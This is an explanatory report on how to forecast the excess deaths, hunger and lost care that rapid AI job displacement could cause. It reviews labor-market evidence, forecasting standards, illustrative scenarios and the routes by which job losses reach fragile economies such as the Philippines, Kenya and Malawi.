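# Forecasting the health and welfare toll of rapid AI labor displacement

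## What a forecast of the human cost has to state

AI labor displacement is involuntary job loss that happens because employers no longer need people to do the work. A forecast of its health and welfare toll estimates the additional deaths, hunger, illness and missed medical care that would follow, usually over a few years and in a named country or group of countries. Forecasters draw on labor economics, epidemiology and development economics, but they cannot yet study the toll directly. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) reviewed the employment studies and judged that AI may already be affecting some groups of workers, but that any overall effect was still hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations. The health evidence therefore comes from factory closures, import competition, recessions and food-price crises.

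A health or finance ministry would want to know how many more people will die, go hungry or lose care if AI removes, say, 3 percent of the country's jobs in three years. The 3 percent is a placeholder, since estimates of job losses vary widely. Estimating how many deaths would result from those losses is harder than estimating the losses themselves.

### The route from adoption to deaths

Every answer to the ministry's question depends on five links, whether or not the forecaster writes them down. First, firms adopt AI, and some of them cut jobs. Second, households lose income. Third, they spend less and pay less tax, which changes prices and public revenue. Fourth, families buy cheaper food, put off treatment, live with more stress and perhaps drink more, while the state may cut the services they would have used. Fifth, these changes lead to deaths, illness and lower life satisfaction.

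In *Artificial intelligence, recessionary pressures and population health*, Occhipinti, Prodan and colleagues (2025) describe a version of this chain for AI that contains a loop. Displaced professionals compete for lower-paid work, wages there fall, households spend less, and firms that never bought AI lay people off too. They argue that the loop starts only once AI has replaced labor beyond some threshold. Below that threshold, AI lowers prices and raises real incomes, which would be good for health. The threshold is a proposal based on economic reasoning, but it complicates forecasting because it means the same link can help or harm depending on how large the shock is.

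A forecast that multiplies the number of displaced workers by a death rate per displaced worker leaves out the harm to everyone else. Abeliansky, Beulmann and Prettner, whose work appears in the review *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), found that exposure to industrial robots worsened the mental health of German workers, partly because they feared losing their jobs. Governments that cut spending in a downturn often cut health workers' pay and posts, according to *Impact of economic recessions on healthcare workers and their crises' responses*. Those cuts affect patients whether or not they have lost a job. Occhipinti and colleagues add that the harm can spread to other countries when rich countries in economic trouble send less aid and investment, buy fewer exports and bring outsourced office work home.

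Errors also compound along the chain. Suppose the estimate for each of the five links could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the final toll is uncertain by a factor of about 2.5. If they are all in the same direction, the factor is 1.5 to the fifth power, or 7.6. Even the sign of the last link is uncertain, because recessions often lower total mortality while suicides and mental illness rise, according to the literature summary in *Regional employment and individual worklessness during the Great Recession*.

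### Six items to write down

Epidemic modelers have already had to agree on what a published forecast should contain. Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, put a draft checklist to a panel of 46 modelers and users of models, who scored each item for importance. The surviving items include the exact outcome, the time horizon and the reason for choosing it, any assumptions about interventions, the uncertainty, and a summary in nontechnical words. Adapted to job losses, a statement that meets the standard might read like this (the numbers are invented):

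> Suppose that 3 percent of jobs disappear in a country of 20 million people between January 2027 and December 2029, and that the government holds health spending constant and adds no income support. There is then an 80 percent probability that deaths of children under 5 in 2027–2031 will exceed the number expected from the 2015–2024 trend by 1,000 to 6,000.

Those two sentences specify a population, a period, a baseline, an outcome, a policy response and a range. If any of these is missing, two readers can take the same figure to mean quite different things.

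A forecast has to state which population it covers, because that choice probably changes the answer most. Generative AI puts 14.2 percent of jobs at risk of automation in high-income countries, against 4.5 percent in low- and middle-income countries, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). Child deaths are concentrated elsewhere. Countries on the World Bank's list of fragile and conflict-affected situations have a quarter of the world's births and half of its under-5 deaths, according to UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026), a summary of the United Nations estimates. A 2 percent rise in under-5 mortality means 0.1 extra deaths per 1,000 births in a country where the rate is 5, and 1.4 where the rate is 71, roughly the average for sub-Saharan Africa in UNICEF's *Child survival*. A global toll computed from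 average job loss and average mortality would be close to useless because it would ignore these differences between countries.

A forecast has to state two periods, one for the job losses and one for the harm. A count that stops after three years will include a child's sudden weight loss but will miss most of the slower damage. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) cites a Danish study of plant closures in which mortality among displaced workers was still above normal two decades later.

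A baseline is what would have happened without the shock, and last year's figure is usually a poor substitute for it. Global under-5 mortality has been falling by 1.5 percent a year since 2015. At that pace, a country with 60 deaths per 1,000 births would have 57.3 three years later. If a job shock stops the decline, the rate doesn't rise, but by the third year about 2.7 more children per 1,000 births die than would have died without the shock.

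Whether job loss appears harmful can depend on the outcome measured. Chan and colleagues found that people's day-to-day mood often holds steady after they lose work, while their life satisfaction, mental health and physical health get worse. A survey of mood would therefore record much less harm than a survey of life satisfaction.

Policy assumptions are probably what forecasters most often leave out, since toll figures rarely come with them. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scenario Design for Infectious Disease Projections* that one decision maker's intervention can be another's uncertainty. For example, a finance ministry can decide to extend unemployment benefits, so it wants the toll forecast with and without the extension. A health ministry may only be able to guess whether the extension will happen.

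A forecast has to state how much probability its range covers and which uncertainties the range includes. The invented example assumes a 3 percent job loss, so its range of 1,000 to 6,000 deaths reflects only uncertainty about the later links, from job loss to child deaths. The total uncertainty about AI's effect on child deaths in that country is wider.

### Forecast, conditional forecast, illustrative scenario

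Runge and colleagues define a forecast as an unconditional prediction of what the forecaster expects to happen, accounting for all the uncertainties. A conditional forecast, which they call a scenario projection, gives the outcome if certain conditions hold and usually leaves open how likely those conditions are. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* describes the distinction as one between "what will happen" and "what would happen if". The ministry's question begins with "if", so it calls for a conditional forecast.

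An illustrative scenario makes a weaker claim than either. It describes one or more imagined paths to show how the parts of a system interact, without assigning a probability to the result, even on the stated assumptions. The simulation study *Generative AI may create a socioeconomic tipping point through labour displacement* is close to this type, because it explores the conditions under which new jobs do or do not offset the losses. Such work can reveal a mechanism that nobody had thought of, but a budget office should not take a death count from it.

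People often call projections, scenarios and reasonable worst cases "forecasts". Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London stressed the differences between them at a workshop on pandemic modeling, written up as *Redefining pandemic preparedness*. The reasonable worst case causes the most trouble, because planners need it and newspapers tend to report it as the expected result.

Conditional forecasts can be combined into an unconditional one. Runge and colleagues give two requirements: the set of conditions has to cover the full spread of uncertainty, and each condition needs a probability. The expected toll is then the sum, over all the job shocks considered, of the probability of each shock times the toll it would cause:

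E[toll] = Σ P(shock) × E[toll | shock]

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance to a small shock that causes no extra deaths, 30 percent to a medium one that causes 10,000, and 10 percent to a large one that causes 60,000. The expected toll is 9,000 deaths, and two-thirds of it comes from the large shock. Small changes in that shock's probability change the total a lot, which is a good reason to publish each shock's probability and death toll along with the total. None of the scenarios in the 17 COVID-19 rounds that Runge and colleagues examined were designed to be weighted by probability and summed in this way.

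Karger and colleagues collected both unconditional and conditional forecasts for the US economy. The unconditional forecasts stayed close to historical trends. Conditional on rapid AI progress, experts expected labor force participation to drop from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the decline. The conditions specified what AI systems can do by 2030 but not how widely they are adopted, and most of the experts' disagreement was about the economic effects of very capable AI rather than the pace of progress. It therefore seems better to condition a health forecast on jobs lost than on AI capabilities. Health researchers can then focus on how job loss affects health, which they know something about, and leave AI's effect on employment to labor economists.

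### The basic measures

The definitions of child mortality and malnutrition here follow UNICEF, the definition of excess deaths follows the World Health Organization's *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025), and the employment measure follows Our World in Data's *Employment-to-population ratio* (2026). The numbers in the examples are invented.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
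|---|---|---|
| Infant mortality rate | Deaths before the first birthday per 1,000 live births | 2,000 deaths among 50,000 births: 40 |
| Under-5 mortality rate | Deaths before the fifth birthday per 1,000 live births | 3,000 deaths among 50,000 births: 60 |
| Wasting | Weight too low for height: more than 2 standard deviations below the median of a healthy reference population | 70 of 1,000 children measured: 7 percent |
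| Stunting | Height too low for age, with the same cutoff | 230 of 1,000 children measured: 23 percent |
| Excess deaths | Observed deaths minus the deaths expected on the baseline | 101,500 observed, 100,000 expected: 1,500 |
| Elasticity | Percentage change in an outcome for a 1 percent change in income or price | At −0.5, a 4 percent fall in income raises infant mortality by 2 percent, from 40 to 40.8 |
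| Employment-to-population ratio | Employed people as a percentage of those aged 15 and older | 600,000 of 1,000,000: 60 percent. If 3 percent of the jobs go and nobody finds another, 58.2 percent |

Each measure has a weakness that matters here. The employment ratio counts anyone who worked at least one hour in the reference week, so a clerk whose hours fall from forty to five still counts as employed. Excess deaths depend heavily on the expected number. If the baseline in the table were 101,000 instead of 100,000, the toll would drop from 1,500 to 500. Excess deaths are also a net figure and can be negative, as they were in countries where pandemic restrictions prevented more deaths from traffic and seasonal flu than the virus caused. An elasticity estimated from small changes in income may not hold for a collapse.

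Wasting responds to hunger within weeks, so it is an attractive way to track a sudden shock, but UNICEF warns that in badly affected countries it can double between seasons. Most countries survey it only every three to five years. If the surveys before and after a job shock are taken in different seasons, they could show a crisis that never happened or hide a real one. Surveys also count only the children who are wasted on the day of the survey, so the worldwide figure of 42.8 million in 2024 understates the number who are wasted at some point in the year.

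Death counts tend to be least reliable in the countries where mortality is highest. Only about 60 countries have registration systems that record all births and deaths accurately. Elsewhere, estimates of child mortality rest mainly on household surveys that ask women about the survival of their children. The 20 countries with the highest under-5 mortality account for 44 percent of under-5 deaths but supply only 11 percent of the data points behind the United Nations estimates. A forecaster working on one of these countries should expect even the baseline to have a wide margin of error.

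### Evidence borrowed from other shocks

The closest precedent is probably industrial robots. O'Brien and colleagues linked exposure to automation in US communities to deaths from overdose and suicide, and found larger effects where manufacturing dominated. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* treats that result as a causal estimate for particular places in the past, and cautions against using it to forecast the effects of the next technology. The same caution applies to any closure, recession or food crisis used as a precedent. AI may differ from them in how fast it acts, how permanent the job losses are, and which workers it affects.

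According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, whereas middle-income countries made up half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. These figures measure use, which is very different from layoffs, but if layoffs do come quickly, each one may do more damage. In Levy Yeyati's model in *Too fast to adjust* (2026), AI eventually automates the same amount of work whatever the pace, and displaced workers have to pass through a retraining system with limited capacity. When adoption speeds up, the queue for retraining lengthens, wages fall in the sectors that take people in, and more workers give up and move to disability benefits or early retirement. In the model, cutting the main phase of adoption from 14.6 years to 4.4 raises the share of displaced workers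 who leave the labor force for good from 8 to 26 percent.

Those percentages come from a calibrated model of a very large shock. Even on the slow path, displacement peaks at 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, and by the model's formula the fast path peaks at about 8.7 percent. The 26 percent figure therefore can't be carried over to a country that loses 3 percent of its jobs in three years, but the same mechanism would operate there, so tripling the job losses could more than triple the toll.

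A forecast has to state whether the job losses will be permanent, because the harm of unemployment grows with its length. Chan and colleagues note that people can usually expect to return to similar work after a recession, while AI may abolish whole categories of job. Occhipinti and colleagues add that fiscal stimulus and low interest rates may be less effective against this kind of loss. Many economists doubt that the losses would be permanent, since earlier technologies created new occupations as they destroyed old ones. If the losses are permanent, studies of recessions will understate the toll. Studies of plant closures should be a somewhat better guide because those jobs do not come back either, although a machinist whose factory shuts can often still look for work as a machinist.

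The workers are different too. Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* reports that many of the jobs generative AI could automate in poorer countries are formal office posts, including the entry-level clerical work that used to lead to better jobs, and that women and younger people hold a disproportionate share of them. The underlying paper, by Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, also found that workers in developing countries do far fewer of the analytical tasks that are exposed to generative AI, even in occupations with high exposure scores, so scores built on rich-country jobs will overstate the risk there. In the United States, one study that Karger and colleagues review found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations. Danish researchers found a similar fall but could not link it to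 firms' use of AI. A mortality estimate based on middle-aged factory workers will not fit a 24-year-old clerk, whose baseline risk of death is much lower, but the loss of her salary may still matter a great deal to the people who live on it and to the government that taxed it.

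## Estimating how many jobs AI will displace, and how fast

The 3 percent of jobs in the ministry's question was a placeholder. To replace it, a forecaster needs to estimate how many jobs will be lost, over how many years, and what share of the affected workers will find other work. Exposure scores are a poor guide to job losses, though they are the obvious place to start because researchers have already scored most occupations.

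### From exposed tasks to lost jobs

Karger and colleagues asked economists which occupations would grow by 2030, and the answers were unrelated to a standard set of exposure scores. Eloundou and colleagues, who created the scores, counted a task as exposed if a language model would at least halve the time it takes. They gave half weight to tasks that would need extra software built around the model.

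Halving the time a task takes need not remove a job. Suppose ten clerks process invoices for a firm's clients and spend 40 percent of their time on exposed tasks. If AI halves that time, eight clerks can do the same work. But if wages are the firm's only cost and it passes on the whole saving, its price falls by 20 percent and clients send more invoices. With ε as the elasticity of demand (the percentage rise in orders for a 1 percent fall in price), the firm now needs

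10 × 0.8^(1 − ε)

clerks. An elasticity of 0.5 leaves work for 8.9 clerks, an elasticity of 1 for all ten, and an elasticity of 2 for 12.5.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labor market of 300 people and 25 firms in which AI systems apply for the same jobs at 70 percent of the human wage. AI raised unemployment by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity of demand was 1.5, by 4.1 points when it was 2, and by 0.7 points when it was 4, even though AI ended up doing about a third of the work in every case. When Fofanah barred firms from adding or cutting positions, unemployment rose by 23.7 points, because every AI hire then kept a person out of a job. Treating exposure to AI as job loss makes the same assumption that the number of positions is fixed.

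When AI cost as much as a person in the simulation, firms dismissed nobody, but unemployment still rose by 9.2 points, more than when AI was cheap. Firms had less reason to expand, and they still filled many openings with AI. Fofanah warns that the parameters are stylized and do not measure real markets, and wages in the model never adjust. The high elasticities also suit a single firm better than a country. A firm that cuts its prices can take customers from its rivals, whose staff then lose work, so a national forecast should probably favor the lower elasticities.

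Firms also have to adopt AI before it can displace jobs. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia, 2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise records through March 2026 and found that use was growing rapidly. But firms differed widely in how fast and how broadly they adopted it, and they were still learning how to fit it into their work.

New kinds of work offset some of the losses, but usually later. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, cite an estimate that about six in ten US workers in 2018 held jobs whose titles were unknown in 1940. Titles added during the 1980s made up 3.8 percent of labor in 1990, and those added during the 1990s made up 11.4 percent in 2000, or roughly 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points a year. New work on that scale could plausibly offset an annual loss of 0.5 percent of jobs, but probably not 3 percent. Esposito and Zhang, who both work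 at the AI company micro1, add that payroll statistics record lost jobs promptly and new ones late, so early figures can overstate displacement for years.

### Hiring falls before layoffs rise

Firms can shrink their workforce without dismissing anyone, and the strongest causal evidence so far suggests that they do. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) studied the coding assistant GitHub Copilot at 5,414 multinational firms. Early adopters of AI tend to be growing faster already, so simply comparing them with other firms would be misleading. Raymond and Dillon instead used the dates on which firms review their GitHub contracts, because a review makes Copilot easier to buy and the firms had set their review schedules before Copilot existed. A year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms whose review was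 still to come.

Among firms that adopted because of a review, technical hiring fell by 29 percent, from about 55 hires a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent, while hiring of experienced engineers held steady. Departures did not rise, and total technical headcount showed no change in the first year. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

A forecast should count jobs that firms leave unfilled as well as layoffs. A graduate whom nobody hires has not strictly been displaced, but the household still misses out on a wage. The forecast should report the two counts separately because most studies of job loss and health follow people who lost a job they already had.

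Without layoffs, firms can shrink an occupation only as fast as workers leave it. If 12 percent leave each year and firms normally replace them all, a 29 percent cut in hiring shrinks the occupation by about 3.5 percent a year, and a complete hiring freeze shrinks it by 12 percent.

### What payrolls and surveys show so far

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from ADP to track between 3.5 and 5 million US workers each month. They found no economy-wide displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in their sample grew by about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

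Young workers did much worse. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others, leaving employment in the exposed group 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace. That gap was 15 percent in July 2025 on the same measure, and older workers show no comparable gap. The better-known figure of 13 percent comes from an earlier version of the study and a different method, so the difference between 13 and 19 percent does not show that the gap grew by that amount. The losses are in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks rather than to help with them. As in the Copilot study, the losses came from reduced hiring, and separations of young workers fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed.

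It is much less clear how much of the gap AI caused. Before any adjustment, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the difference to 9 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8 points, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. AI's effect might operate through education, in which case the controls remove part of a real effect. But Raymond and Dillon estimate that at least half of the drop in technical hiring since 2022 came from a slump that hit both adopters and non-adopters of AI.

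Even the whole gap amounts to a small share of jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed fifths. A 21-point gap among those exposed workers is at most 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample over three and a half years, or about a third of a percent a year. If AI caused half the gap, the figure is about a sixth of a percent a year. Exposed occupations make up a larger share of the sample than of the US economy, so the national figure is probably lower.

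Other sources find smaller effects. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the US government's household survey and found that unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers. Nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but were not searching generally raised the rate by almost two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. This result and the larger effects found elsewhere can both be true, since a graduate who misses out on a programming job and works in a shop counts as employed.

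Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations. They also found that terminations had fallen, and that total employment at employers that used AI heavily was about the same as elsewhere.

Asking workers directly gives a somewhat higher count. In a YouGov poll of 1,250 US workers in the summer of 2026, about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). That is only about 40 people, and workers often do not know why their employer let them go. Twice as many respondents said they had found a job that did not exist before AI.

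The effect shows some signs of spreading. Richardson, writing for ADP Research, reports that employment in highly exposed occupations fell 0.2 percent in the year to June 2026 but grew 0.6 percent in the least exposed. Wilkins (2026), in *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment*, reports a Goldman Sachs analysis that links exposure to unemployment in finance, telecoms and other fields outside tech. Both analyses compare exposed with unexposed work, so both could reflect the same slump that Raymond and Dillon identified.

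The unemployment rate is a poor measure of job displacement because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In the US it fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026 because people had left the labor force, which shrank by 1 million over the year (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). The employment-to-population ratio, at 59.3 percent in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), is a better baseline because it falls when people lose their jobs, whether or not they look for new ones. It also falls as a population ages, so a forecaster has to subtract that trend.

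### What economists expect

The most detailed forecasts come from Karger and colleagues, who surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with a record of accuracy, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average to complete. Most of the experts they invited did not take part. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so they reweighted the economists' answers.

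Respondents considered three levels of AI capability by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including the work of all freelance programmers, paralegals and clerks. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 percent, the moderate 47 percent and the rapid 14 percent. AI has advanced quickly since the survey closed, so the same economists might well give the rapid scenario a higher probability today.

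For 2050, the median economist expected 59.2 percent of US adults to be in the labor force in the slow scenario and 55.0 percent in the rapid one, with the moderate scenario in between. The estimate that AI would eliminate around 10 million jobs comes from this 4.2-point gap. These medians leave out much of the economists' uncertainty. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' probability distributions for the rapid scenario, the tenth percentile was 44.8 percent, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

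Labor force participation includes people looking for work, so a health forecaster has to convert it into jobs. Economists expected unemployment of 5 percent in the slow scenario and 6 percent in the rapid one. Combining the medians, a rough method, gives 4.6 percent fewer jobs under rapid progress than under slow progress at the start of 2030, and about 8 percent fewer in 2050. The economists therefore seem to expect more than half of the loss within about four years, which the 2050 figure alone doesn't show.

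### Why speed matters

The retraining queue in Levy Yeyati's model shows how much longer displaced workers wait when more of them need new jobs at once. The system can place at most Z percent of the workforce in a year. If U percent of the workforce is waiting, the number it places each year is

Z × (1 − e^(−1.26 U/Z)).

The 1.26 comes from US training records and implies an average wait of nine or ten months when there is no queue. Levy Yeyati's main case sets Z at about 2.6 percent. The average wait is then about a year if 1 percent of the workforce is waiting, just over two years if 5 percent is, and nearly four years if 10 percent is.

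If capacity is half as large, 24 percent of displaced workers permanently leave the labor force when adoption is slow, and 45 percent when it is fast. Older workers are the most likely to leave. In the US survey that Levy Yeyati used to calibrate the model, about 18 percent of displaced workers aged 55 to 67 had left the labor force, compared with 4 percent of those aged 20 to 34. In the main case, one more worker displaced at the peak of the slow transition costs the rest of the queue the equivalent of 1.3 years of average earnings.

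Esposito and Zhang reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, hired hours fall by 4.6 percent if firms get the whole efficiency gain at once, because it takes time to find more customers for their products. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hours fall by a quarter of a percent and then recover.

Economists who expect slow displacement point out that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to change the economy. The evidence since 2022 has so far supported their view. Esposito and Zhang found no relationship between exposure to AI and job flows through early 2026, though they note that their model predicts this at the current pace of adoption. Fairlie and Wu note that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he expected more displacement by now.

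The argument for fast displacement is that this record mostly describes older tools. Raymond and Dillon's data end in June 2025, before enterprise versions of coding agents such as Claude Code were available. By then, two and a half years after Copilot's launch, 62 percent of their firms had adopted it, and adopters generally bought licenses for most of their technical staff. Vendors can sell the next product through the same contracts, so a better tool may not face the same delay. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years. Little in the payroll data supports that, but the current pace is a weak guide to the effects of more capable systems, and it would be imprudent to forecast by extrapolation alone.

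### Three scenarios

These scenarios are for a rich country and use the United States for scale. "Jobs lost" is the percentage of starting employment lost to layoffs and to positions that firms leave unfilled because of AI. Anyone who finds other work, including work that AI created, counts as re-employed.

| Scenario | Jobs lost | Years taken | Share re-employed by the end | Net fall in employment | Still without work, US |
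|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 percent | 10 | 90 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.3 million |
| Middle | 5 percent | 5 | 75 percent | 1.3 percent | 2 million |
| Fast | 12 percent | 4 | 55 percent | 5.4 percent | 9 million |

The slow scenario assumes that AI caused about half of the gap among young workers and that job losses continue at the present pace. The middle scenario assumes that AI caused all of the gap and that losses then triple as adoption spreads, to 1 percent of jobs a year, the pace in the ministry's question. The fast scenario ends with a net loss slightly larger than economists' forecasts imply for rapid AI progress by 2030. In that scenario, US unemployment would reach about 9 percent if everyone without work kept looking, so it is not a worst case.

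The re-employment shares come from Levy Yeyati's formula, assuming that job losses are spread evenly over the period and that there is no queue at the start. The formula gives 92, 80 and 61 percent, which are rounded down here because some people stop looking for work. Nobody has measured the capacity figure, and it affects the shares far more when displacement is fast. Halving it lowers the formula's result from 92 to 91 percent in the slow scenario and from 61 to 39 percent in the fast one.

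Firms might adopt even very capable systems slowly, so the 14 percent chance that economists gave to rapid AI progress is not the probability of the fast scenario. The table also leaves out pay. A programmer who now stocks shelves counts as re-employed, so the net fall in employment will understate the loss of household income.

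## How job losses from AI reach fragile economies

A fragile economy has little room in its public budget, limited social protection and weak health services, so a modest shock can do a lot of damage. Such economies appear less exposed to AI. The World Bank estimates that 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk, less than a third of the share in high-income countries. Job advertisements so far show a similar pattern. In a study of 84 economies that the Bank cites, postings for the roles AI can most easily replace fell markedly in high-income countries after the release of ChatGPT. The fall elsewhere was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although online postings represent poor countries badly.

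But that 4.5 percent of jobs probably brings in a larger share of a poor country's exports and taxes. The estimate also leaves out effects that start abroad. A hotel cleaner in Dubai who loses her job stops sending money to Manila, and a European government that collects less tax may cut its aid to Malawi. The gains from AI may not arrive in time to make up for these losses. Dawn reports that the study behind the estimate found that workers whose jobs AI could automate are often online already, while many of those whom AI could help lack reliable internet access.

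### Outsourced services

AI job losses reach fragile economies most directly through call centers and back offices that serve foreign clients, because most of those clients are in countries where firms use AI heavily. In the Philippines, the industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That revenue equals about 8 percent of the country's GDP. The World Bank puts employment at 1.3 million, possibly because it defines the sector more narrowly.

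The industry is still growing. Its largest segment, which includes the contact centers, added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025. AI could still be displacing workers, since hiring might have been stronger without it. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that the industry association has cut its forecast for 2028 from 2.5 million jobs to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. According to The Straits Times, the old target would have required growth of 9.6 percent a year, so the cut looks partly like a correction of an unrealistic goal.

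The association's slower scenario matters more for a health forecast. Revenue rises from about $40 billion to $43.3 billion by 2028 while employment falls from 1.89 to 1.85 million, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026). Export earnings would hold up while fewer families earned wages from the industry, so a forecaster who tracked only trade figures would miss the harm. And if Philippine firms spend the extra revenue on American AI software, the export figure will overstate how much money stays in the country.

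A collapse in orders would be much worse than either scenario. If foreign clients withdrew a fifth of their work, the Philippines would lose about $8 billion a year, or 1.6 percent of GDP, and about 380,000 jobs.

Researchers disagree on whether AI is reducing outsourcing. The World Bank cites one large freelance platform on which jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 percent in 2025. It also cites studies that found no effect and others in which AI made foreign workers more productive and so more attractive to hire. The freelance figure is probably a poor guide to call centers, whose clients sign longer contracts. In South Asia, listings for the white-collar jobs that AI can most easily replace have fallen by about 20 percent. Hiring there slowed more at local affiliates of multinationals, which can easily move work across borders, than at purely local firms. In India, it slowed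 most for entry-level office jobs.

Job postings can show such a change within weeks, but layoffs take longer to appear. Philippine employers can place workers on "floating status", which suspends their work for up to six months without ending their employment. Ammachchi reports allegations that the US company TTEC did this to at least 1,500 call-center staff. American politics also makes the data harder to interpret. Congress is considering a bill to keep call centers in the United States, and the prospect of restrictions could discourage clients from expanding in the Philippines regardless of what AI can do. One way to separate the effects of AI from those of the bill would be to compare teams that serve American clients with teams that serve British or Australian ones.

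### Remittances, taxes, aid and commodities

Generative AI cannot do the work of most migrants who clean, build or care for people, but these migrants can still lose their jobs if their host country goes into recession or displaced office workers compete for the same jobs. In the fast scenario for a rich country, employment falls by a net 5.4 percent. If migrants lost work at that rate everywhere and the rest sent home as much as before, remittances would also fall by 5.4 percent. Migrants often have weaker job protection than citizens, so remittances could fall further. Some migrants will draw on savings to keep sending money, which would delay the fall by a few months.

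Tax revenue may fall by a larger share than employment. If one worker in six pays income tax, and every job at risk belongs to one of these taxpayers, the 4.5 percent of jobs at risk would account for 27 percent of income-tax payers. The second assumption is extreme, but many of the exposed jobs are formal office posts, and few other people pay income tax in a mostly informal economy. Some of the lost wages will also become profits for AI companies abroad, which the government will struggle to tax. Payroll tax revenue falls the month wages stop, but spending cuts usually wait for the next budget, so a clinic might lose staff a year or more after the layoffs.

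Aid depends on a donor country's politics as well as its income. If the donor sets aid as a fixed share of national income, aid falls automatically in a downturn, and a parliament looking for savings can cut it much further. Where aid pays for clinics and medicines, these cuts harm patients even if nobody in their country has lost a job to AI.

Commodity exporters could gain or lose. If displaced workers in rich countries spend less, demand for raw materials falls. But companies building data centers need copper and other minerals, several of which come mainly from developing countries. Zambia, which depends on copper, might benefit from the same boom through which the Philippines loses some of its call centers. The World Bank also warns that data centers could push up energy prices, which would hurt countries that import fuel.

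### The loss of a future path

Some of the harm would come from jobs that are never created. In Kenya, information technology, professional services and finance provided 2 percent of jobs between 2006 and 2019 but 19 percent of growth, according to the World Bank. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have set themselves up as hubs for service exports in a region where youth unemployment exceeds 25 to 30 percent in some countries. If clients use AI instead of opening new offices there, a count of displaced workers would not include the missing jobs, because nobody would have been laid off.

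A forecaster who uses Kenya's past growth as the baseline to 2035 assumes that services will keep contributing to it as they did. If they don't, incomes will be lower than the baseline, and in poor countries lower incomes generally mean more child deaths. Factories may not offer an alternative, because robots that can do complex tasks make cheap labor less of an advantage.

There is little sign so far that the path has closed. Between 2012 and 2023, the sectors most exposed to AI increased their share of employment in poorer countries. Good machine translation could even widen the path by letting people sell services in languages they do not speak.

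The next table applies one test shock to each route. The figures marked "assumed" and the 5 percent annual growth used for Kenya are round numbers that a forecaster should replace with current national data. The lags are rough judgments.

| Route | Country and size | Test shock | Direct loss | Data and lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced services | Philippines: 8 percent of GDP | Clients withdraw a fifth of the work | 1.6 percent of GDP | Job postings: weeks. Industry headcount: 6 to 12 months |
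| Remittances | Philippines: 8 percent of GDP (assumed) | Remittances fall by 5.4 percent | 0.4 percent of GDP | Central bank totals: 1 to 3 months |
| Tax revenue | Philippines: 15 percent of lost income (assumed) | The outsourcing shock in the first row | 0.2 percent of GDP, part of the 1.6 percent | Payroll tax: 1 to 2 months. Company tax: a year |
| Foreign aid | Malawi: 10 percent of national income (assumed) | Donors cut a fifth | 2 percent of national income | Donor budgets: months. Official aid statistics: 1 to 2 years |
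| Commodity demand | Zambia: copper exports worth 25 percent of GDP (assumed) | The copper price falls by 10 percent | 2.5 percent of GDP | Prices: same day. Export receipts: 1 to 6 months |
| Future service exports | Kenya: 19 percent of growth | Half of that contribution disappears for ten years | GDP 4.4 percent lower in the tenth year | Entry-level postings and new foreign investment: 1 to 2 years. GDP: 5 to 10 years |

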